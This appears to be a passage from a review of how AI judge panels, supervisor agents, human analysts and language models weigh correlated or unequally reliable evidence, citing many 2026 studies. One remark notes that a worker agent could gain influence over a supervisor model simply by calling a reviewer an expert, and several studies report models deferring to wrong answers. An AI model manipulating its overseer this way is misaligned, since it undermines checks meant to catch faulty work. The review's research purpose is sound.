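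Other researchers have had somewhat better results from modelling dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each judge a weight and add a term for each pair of judges. The pair terms matter when two judges are correlated differently on true and false claims. Otherwise the terms cancel, and a weighted vote with corrected weights is enough. They report better results than the classical methods on three tasks with six models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared voting rules when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections carried different penalties. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of votes needed for acceptance to suit the penalties, while assuming independence,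 reduced this to 52.50. Modelling the dependence as well reduced it to 50.77.

### How far Kohli's result extends

In all four of Kohli's tasks, a judge chooses between two or three short answers, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. Li and Hai included code review, along with fact verification, mathematics and truthfulness, and found substantial dependence among 28 models. They estimate correlations between hidden scores behind the votes, so their values are on a different scale from Kohli's. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. In their simplest model, an unlimited panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time at that correlation. Asking one model three times added almost nothing, because its answers were nearly identical.

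The models in Kohli's panel are also old, and include GPT-4o from 2024. Chen tested 67 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the majority vote of three was less accurate than the best of the three, by an average of 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, also found that voting was less accurate than the best single model. Fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best one, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

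A more serious objection is that the human majority label, which is treated as the truth, may be wrong. Every judge that gives the right answer is then counted as mistaken on the same item, which inflates the measured correlation. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most. Some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the number was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a majority of annotators.

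### A panel that beat its best judge

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran a panel with almost the same effective size in *SynthAVE* and got a different result. They created 21 judges by giving seven models from different families three prompts each. Each judge read a synthetic product description and decided whether it supported a stated attribute (such as "colour: silver"), contradicted it or left it open. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority was right on about 95% of the 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

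Part of this lead comes from how the researchers established the correct answers. The program that wrote the descriptions had assigned each one a label in advance. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without review, and an expert decided the rest. If the majority and the program made the same error, the panel therefore counted as correct and a judge that gave the right answer counted as mistaken.

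In an audit, an expert checked 400 of the automatically accepted labels and overturned 12, all in cases where the judges had disagreed. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this that about 2.1% of the final labels are wrong. Subtracting those cases lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%, while the best judge's true accuracy could be higher or lower than 92.1%. The panel is probably still more accurate, because the best judge could match it only by being right in many of the cases where the majority was wrong. A second annotator overturned only 5 of the 400, and at that rate the panel would be more accurate even if the best judge had been right in every case where the majority was wrong.

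The quality of the judges doesn't explain the remaining difference. A vote is usually most likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good, but Scarinci and colleagues' judges ranged from 76% to 92%, a wider spread than Kohli's on MNLI.

The pattern of errors is a more likely explanation. Two panels with similar pairwise correlations can differ in how often most of their members fail together. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges chose the same wrong label for 29 items. In the product audit, the expert found no errors among 100 unanimous verdicts, although a sample that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. These verdicts also matched the program's label, which gave them support from outside the panel. The task may have helped too, since a description either mentions a silver finish or doesn't, while people often disagree about what a sentence implies.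 Separating these explanations would require running both panels on the same items, which nobody has done.

### Tracing and discounting shared origins

A checker can't correct for a shared source unless it knows the source is shared. Wu recommends recording where each item of evidence came from, along with what it asserts, how reliable it is and why. For the patch, the supervisor would need to know which model each reviewer runs on, which documents it read, and whether it saw the other reviewers' comments first. An objection that only cites another reviewer's comment should then count as a copy.

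When sources share an origin but still do some work of their own, Wu suggests adding up the log likelihood ratios within the group and multiplying the sum by

1 / (1 + r × (group size − 1))

This is the effective number of votes applied to a group. Suppose that three reviewers object to the patch after reading the same summary of the bug report. Each objection has a log likelihood ratio of −1.10, and the tests and the worker's report still count as before:

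| Correlation within the group | Weight of the three objections | Probability that the bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | −3.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −1.65 | 0.40 |
| 1 (copies) | −1.10 | 0.54 |

Wu describes the discount as a rule of thumb and has neither fitted nor tested it. It works fairly well for the reviewer who copies half the time. If both reviewers object, the discount gives a combined likelihood ratio of 0.23, compared with the exact figure of 0.25. But if the second reviewer doesn't object, it gives 0.76 instead of 0.67, because it shrinks the evidence even though the disagreement shows the second reviewer was thinking independently.

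### Choosing judges that fail on different cases

People usually seek independence by using models from different companies, which works better than using several prompts with one model. In Scarinci and colleagues' test, three judges from different families averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. In Kohli's panel, rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

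Judges from different model families can still share errors. In Kohli's study, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Gorbett and colleagues found that, for 15 open models, choosing pairs from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lowering the correlation has a limited effect because it changes only the second term of their formula, and two inaccurate judges will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent.

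An engineer therefore has to consider both the accuracy of the sources and the correlation between their errors. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition for using agreement between models as a check. A different kind of evidence may help more than another opinion. A third reviewer who reads the same misleading bug report will probably repeat the first two reviewers' mistake, while running the program on the user's original input might expose it.

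### Which verdicts to check again

A panel can also ask a separate verifier to review some of its verdicts. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows with an exact model that sending close votes to the verifier can be the wrong choice when workers share a source, even though a 5–4 verdict is usually less certain than a 9–0 verdict.

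In the model, nine workers vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. But in 10% of cases something misleads them all, such as a bad document, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. Working through the model gives these error rates for each split:

| Vote | Share of cases | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if there were no shared failures |
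|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 16.0% | 24.3% | 0.0004% |
| 8–1 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 0.006% |
| 7–2 | 28.9% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 6–3 | 16.5% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 5–4 | 7.5% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

Unanimous verdicts are the least reliable. Nine workers all go wrong by chance in only about one in two million cases, but when they share a bad source, all nine repeat its mistake in 39% of cases. A 9–0 vote for a wrong answer therefore almost always comes from one shared mistake. Overall, the workers are unanimously wrong in 3.9% of cases and unanimously right in 12.1%.

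Without any checks, the panel is wrong in 11.75% of cases. A verifier that errs 2% of the time reduces this to 9.98% if it reviews the 5–4 and 6–3 votes, and to 9.41% if it reviews the same number of cases at random. Reviewing the cases with the largest expected benefit, starting with the unanimous ones, reduces it to 6.73%. The ranking of these methods depends on how badly the shared source misleads the workers. If they are wrong in 80% of the cases it affects instead of 90%, reviewing close votes leaves a lower error rate (7.93%) than reviewing at random (9.06%).

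These results describe a model, and the real panels differ from it. On MNLI, Kohli's judges were wrong in 9.1% of unanimous verdicts and 36.9% of split ones, so split votes were better to check first. But about a tenth of the panel's wrong verdicts were unanimous, and a supervisor that reviewed only split votes would miss them. Krishnamaneni suggests labelling a sample of cases at every vote margin to learn where the errors are.

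Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

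The verifier must not depend on the source that misled the workers. In Krishnamaneni's milder case, a verifier that always fails when the workers share a bad source raises the panel's error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%, even if it reviews every verdict. If the reviewers of a patch all worked from a summary of the bug report, for example, the verifier should read the original report.

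## Do people give evidence of different quality the right weight?

When a supervisor agent escalates a patch, a person has to weigh the evidence instead. People also supply many of the labels that engineers use to test AI checkers. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people weigh evidence, often using tasks simple enough that the right answer can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. People usually change their minds in the right direction, but how much they change them often depends on things that shouldn't matter.

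### Strength and weight

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how much credence it deserves, which depends on things like the writer's credibility or the size of a sample. (This is closer to Keynes's sense of "weight" than to Good's.)

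They asked students to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. The students saw 12 samples of between 3 and 33 spins, each with more heads than tails, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. An early version of the paper, which Tversky (1990) included in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes 16 students and a $20 prize for the most accurate.

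By Bayes' theorem, each head multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. From even odds, five heads and no tails give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. Nineteen heads and 14 tails give exactly the same odds, because 14 of the heads cancel the tails. The students saw these samples very differently:

| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
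|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.925 |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 0.88 | 0.645 |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 0 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.595 |

The students were overconfident when a small sample was lopsided and underconfident when a large one was nearly balanced. After 33 spins of the coin, the median student's answer was 0.60, which is the answer a Bayesian would give after seeing a single head.

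In another of the manuscript's experiments, 40 students learned how likely each coin was to favour heads before seeing ten spins. When that probability was 0.90 and the spins came out five heads and five tails, the evidence cancelled out, so the answer should have stayed at 0.90. The median answer was 0.60, so the students gave the base rate some weight, but too little.

In the other, 50 students were given a result of seven heads in 12 spins and estimated the probability that the coin was the first of two types, which landed heads 60% of the time. When the second type landed heads 50% of the time, the correct probability was 0.54 and the median answer was 0.55. When the second type landed heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability rose to 0.95, but the median answer rose only to 0.65. The students had mostly judged how well the spins fitted the first type and paid little attention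 to how badly they fitted the second. A person who does this with the patch will overrate the worker's report of success, which is nearly as likely if the bug remains as if it is fixed.

The coins in that test were imaginary, and a prize for the single best performer is a poor incentive to state one's true beliefs. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (2015), Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues repeated the test with real dice and better incentives. They chose one of two cups at random and hid the choice. The ten-sided dice in one cup had six white sides and four blue, and those in the other had four white and six blue. After each roll of 3 to 17 dice, 111 people at Durham University bet at 19 different odds on which cup had been chosen. The researchers inferred the participants' beliefs from these bets.

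Small, extreme samples again had more influence than equally informative large ones, but the difference averaged only 6.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the same comparisons in the original study. People were also underconfident after every kind of sample, including five dice of one colour, when their confidence was 0.70 but should have been 0.88. These figures are adjusted for people's dislike of risk, which affects how they bet. Without that adjustment, the average difference is about 12 points and people are slightly overconfident after five dice of one colour. The bias therefore looks real, but its size, and whether people ever overreact, depend on how researchers measure belief.

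In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found a related pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. People reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, meaning those with a likelihood ratio far from 1. The researchers explain this by people's imprecise sense of how strong a signal is. Someone with this tendency would give too much weight to the worker's report (a ratio of 1.10) and too little to a failed test (0.07).

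### The dilution effect

An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change a judgement. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley showed in 1981 that it often does. In one of their studies, social work students judged how likely a client was to be a child abuser. Disturbing facts about the client made abuse seem likely, but adding neutral details, such as that he managed a hardware store, made it seem less likely. The researchers called this the dilution effect.

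People would show this effect if they averaged evidence instead of adding it up. Passing tests raise the probability that the bug is fixed from 0.5 to 0.76. If the supervisor then learns that the worker wrote the patch on a Tuesday, the probability should stay at 0.76. Averaging the log-odds of the two facts (1.15 and 0) would lower it to 0.64.

However, people may have a good reason to use the extra details. In ordinary conversation, speakers try to say only what is relevant. A student who reads about the hardware store may assume that the experimenter mentioned it because it matters, perhaps as a sign of a stable life. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports a test of this explanation using positive and negative information about a product. Irrelevant information diluted people's judgements except when they had reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied.

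Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer a different explanation. Their two experiments suggest that a supposedly irrelevant detail changes how well a person fits a category. A detail unusual for the category weakens predictions based on that category, and a typical one can strengthen them. On this view, the original studies found dilution because their details happened to make people seem less typical.

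Most of these experiments have no correct answer to compare with, so they show that two judgements differ without showing which is wrong. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* avoids this problem by using simple visual stimuli with known likelihood ratios. People's judgements were fairly accurate when they saw relevant and irrelevant evidence together. When they saw the relevant evidence alone, they overestimated its strength, perhaps because they guessed what the missing evidence would have shown. Adding the irrelevant evidence therefore made their judgements more accurate. Dilution is a reliable finding, but it isn't always evidence that people combine items badly.

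### The illusion of consensus

A person reading several reports also has to notice when they come from one source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do in *The Illusion of Consensus*, which reports five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

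The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's:

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| The Japan articles, with people identifying the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| The Japan articles, among people who had said different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
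| Articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. People could usually pick out the experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply overlooked the repetition. Half the people in the fourth experiment had said beforehand that articles citing different sources were more believable than articles citing the same one, but even they did not rate the two sets significantly differently.

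That doesn't prove that people treated the two sets as equal. The repeated source had slightly less effect in every row, and the fourth row compares only about 40 people per group, so a real six-point difference could easily go undetected. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, they found that people discounted the repeated source somewhat.

The result was very different for the articles about bears, whose sources were students who said they had or had not seen one. People gave little extra weight to four articles about one sighting, so they evidently can recognise repetition and allow for it when the question is who saw what.

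Repetition can also be informative, because four journalists who choose the same economist may have checked that the economist is a leading authority. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by using student essays, but acknowledge that students might also pick the most persuasive source. Repeating a claim adds no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1) only if the person would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Nobody knows how selective the journalists or students in these experiments were supposed to be, so nobody can calculate exactly how much people should have discounted their articles.

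Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested another explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), that people may suspect experts who agree have all used the same data. People gave one repeated source as much weight as several independent ones when it was unclear whether the experts had used separate data. When the materials made clear that they had, people gave the independent sources more weight. A supervisor that escalates a patch with three objections should therefore state which reviewers examined the code themselves.

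### Bias and noise

The studies so far mostly compare average or median answers, which conceal how much individuals differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) is about those differences. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements. Noise is the variation among judgements that ought to be identical, measured by their standard deviation. The two combine in a simple way:

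mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This follows from splitting each person's error into two parts: the difference between their judgement and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the error gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because the differences from the group's average add up to zero.

Suppose three people assess the patch from the running example, for which the correct probability is 0.54, and give 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. Their average is 0.65, so the bias is 0.11 and its square is about 0.012. The squared noise is 0.035, which makes up most of the mean squared error of 0.047. Averaging nine such people's answers would cut the squared noise to about 0.004 if their deviations were independent, but it would not change the bias, which includes any error they all share.

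Kahneman and colleagues measured noise at an insurance company by having several underwriters independently price policies for the same realistic cases, which executives had written. For every pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. Executives typically expect a figure of about 10%. The median was 55%, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700. The median for the company's claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, was 43%.

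An audit like this doesn't require anyone to know the right price, so a team could run one on its own code reviewers by giving them the same patches. But it can't detect bias, because reviewers who all make the same mistake will appear consistent. The formula also treats errors in both directions alike and penalises large ones heavily, which may not match the harm they do. If the patch were for the payment system, with its threshold of 0.95, all three people would reject it, so their disagreement would do no harm.

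### A structured remedy

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve their analysts' judgement with a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Its main purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and rely on evidence that supports what one already believes. It asks the analyst to do the following:

1. List all the hypotheses and the relevant evidence.
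2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
3. Delete items that don't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
4. Count the inconsistent marks and favour the hypothesis with the fewest.
5. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and list future findings that would support or undermine it.

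In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then used it. The others worked as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

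The figures in the task show how the method can go wrong. The third column below counts the facts about the man that fit fewer than half of a tribe's members. The last two columns give the results of Bayes' theorem, first treating the tribes as equal in size and then using their real sizes. Both assume that the facts are independent within each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Facts against | Probability, ignoring tribe size | Correct probability |
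|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Counting the facts against each tribe leaves three tribes tied, including the right answer, Conda, and rules out the second most likely tribe. Giving double weight to facts that fit only 10% of a tribe doesn't break the tie. Someone who weighed the facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four. ACH includes no guidance on base rates, and only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it.

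Nine of the 25 ACH analysts chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 other analysts who gave an answer. The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. The training did change how analysts worked. More of the ACH analysts considered all 12 facts (23, against 17 of the others), took account of how well each fact distinguished between the tribes (20 against 8), and checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions (15 against 1).

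But the ACH analysts were less consistent than the untrained ones. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. All 16 of the untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could check reached a conclusion that matched their reasoning. Most ACH analysts also ignored the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, and counted consistent evidence as well. Most of the untrained group also used both kinds, which suggests that they had little tendency to overlook inconsistent evidence, a form of confirmation bias, to begin with.

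The result could therefore reflect poor training as much as a poor method. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) had a similar problem, because its participants showed no confirmation bias and did not apply the method properly. Real intelligence cases are also much less tidy than the tribes task, with unreliable sources and no exact frequencies. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse under those conditions, but nobody has shown this.

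In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe. The ACH group was slightly less accurate than the other group. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then combined them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

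## Do language models give reliable evidence more weight?

In the illusion-of-consensus experiments, some people said that independent sources are more believable but didn't give them significantly more weight. This gap can be starker in language models. A model may identify the source with the better record almost every time, yet give the same verdict when the two sources' records are swapped. In the running example, a supervisor like this could quote the reviewer's error rates and still ignore them when judging the patch.

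### Exchanging two track records

Zhang and colleagues used 500 invented scenarios to measure separately whether models recognise the more reliable source and whether they give its account more weight. In the main test, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is, and the model chooses which account to support. One source's earlier reports matched later checks seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the model's choices move towards the source that now has the better record. In a separate conversation, they ask the model which source has the better record. They made 24,000 requests to each of 13 models.

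A report from a source that is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds by 7, while one from a source that is right half the time leaves them unchanged. If the reports are otherwise equal, a checker should always side with the source that has the better record to be right as often as possible, so its choices should move by 100 points. Zhang and colleagues mark neither answer as correct because the evidence leaves the question open, so their figures measure how much a cue influences the model, not the model's accuracy.

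The table gives the results for nine models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last four columns show how many percentage points each model's choices moved when the researchers changed one feature. A minus sign means the choices moved in the opposite direction.

| Model | Identified the better record | Records exchanged | Separate or shared origin | Time of the event | Order in the text |
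|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
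| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol identified the better source about equally well, but the records had no effect on Qwen's choices and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. The other four models, all small, identified the better record at most 76% of the time, which may be why the records had only a weak effect on their choices.

These percentages can overstate how much a model recognises about the sources' records. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly in 99% of trials, but recovered both sources' exact scores in only 54.5%. When the two records were equal, it never identified them as equal. It may identify the better source without detecting how much better it is. That can't explain why it didn't use the records, because identifying the better source is enough to choose between the two.

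The models also differed in how they used other cues. GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records but responded strongly to whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in that test. In another test, a second speaker either passed on the first speaker's observation or brought a new one. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7, compared with 8.7 for Qwen3.5-27B in the table. A model's response to independence therefore depends on how the evidence is arranged, so a single weight can't summarise it. The quality of the current evidence, such as whether a photograph showed all or only part of the identifier, moved no model's choices by more than about 15 points.

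The time of an event is often relevant, because a later observation may show that something has changed. The order in which a text presents two reports is not evidence, yet it moved Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B by 39.4 in the other. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss these effects, because all nine models in the table were right at least 96.8% of the time when a trusted record settled the question.

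### Making the model use what it knows

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records, without giving them any new evidence. For the two larger models, exchanging the records had these effects across all 500 scenarios, in percentage points:

| What the model read | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The original scenario | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The scenario plus irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
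| The scenario plus the relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The scenario plus the same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts plus a principle for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Repeating facts that the model had already read made a difference. Organising them added little, but giving the model a general principle for weighing evidence, which didn't reveal the answer, added 39 to 47 points. None of these changes shifted the score of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, by more than 0.6 points, although the principle made it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin.

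Restating the facts also reduced the effect of text order, from 41.8 to 6.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Irrelevant text of similar length lowered the effect to 16.0, so much of the reduction did not depend on the facts. An engineer who tests a new prompt without such a control could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong part of the prompt.

Prompts don't always make models give reliable evidence more weight. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on claims backed by impossible statistics, such as an invalid confidence interval. When the models reviewed a claim on its own, they always criticised it, though in one of the three subject areas they rarely identified the numerical fault. When the same source appeared among others, they chose it as the most credible 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when it gave minimal support for its claim. Telling the models to verify the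 claims did not solve the problem. They apparently treated precise numbers as a sign of credibility, even when they could recognise that the numbers made no sense if they reviewed the claim alone.

### When the model has to know the source's reputation

Zhang and colleagues' scenarios state each source's record, but a model that searches the web usually sees only a site's name and has to rely on what it learned about that site in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores that combine several published ratings. They chose equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at three levels of popularity to separate the influence of reliability from that of popularity.

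Each trial starts with a question that has a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. After the model answers, the researchers tell it that a site gave a certain figure and ask what it thinks now. For every site, the figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, smaller versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The newest, GPT-5, came out in 2025, and all the companies except Mistral now have models several releases newer.

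Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of a model's update and the reliability of the site. A value of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always produced larger updates, and 0 that there was no relationship. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. This measure pools questions whose answers differ greatly in scale, which could weaken the correlation. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared updates on the same question with the same multiplier, the models made the larger update for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, about as often as chance. Update size correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations are tiny.

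Truth discernment is the correlation between how much a model updates on a claim and how much closer that claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. It ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models did better on this measure but not on source discernment. More knowledge helps a model identify implausible figures, whatever their source, but doesn't help it choose between two equally plausible ones.

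The models partly misjudged the sites and also made only partial use of their own judgements. When asked to rate each site before updating, they gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they knew something about the sites. Their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores.

No prompt was best on every measure. Asking models for a rating first improved source discernment, though it remained low. Telling them to combine their first answer with the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also improved source discernment, but they updated too much and gave up correct answers more often. Asking them to check their original answer first helped them keep correct ones, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth.

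### Percentages, labels and hearsay

Models respond more clearly to a source's reliability when the prompt states its accuracy as a percentage next to its claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) by taking multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer. All four models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a source with an excellent record may deserve more trust than the model's own answer.

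A model can also resist false claims without weighing sources well. In a related test, half the claims were correct and the model had started with a wrong answer. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 was much harder than Sonnet 5 to mislead or to correct.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a user's report of a lookup tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as an answer directly from the tool. A supervisor that did the same would give a worker's statement that the tests passed almost as much weight as the test log. In the earlier example, the log had a likelihood ratio of 3.17 and the worker's statement only 1.66.

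In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four other models in five languages. Their table can be reduced to how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one that a source had chosen:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
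| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma and Claude responded to a source's stated accuracy, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly did. All four followed an unnamed "subject expert" more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, although the margins of error overlap for every model except Claude. The "expert" label comes with no accuracy record, so a worker could gain influence over such a supervisor just by calling a reviewer an expert. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off optional reasoning, and the models might have used the percentages better with it on.

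Models also rank types of source when they aren't given a record. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually showed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they showed the opposite preference.

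Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When a government agency's table conflicted with two copies of a table from one social media account, the models favoured the account's table. When the conflicting table appeared only once but named two accounts as its sources, they still favoured the government's table. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough.

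The wording around a fact can change how much weight models give it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a situation and a new piece of information, introduced either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the change in probability by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points in 13 of 15 model configurations. Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but in several configurations the models also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often. Jhang couldn't determine how large the reduction should have been, because the data specify only whether each fact should raise or lower the probability.

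### Why the studies seem to disagree

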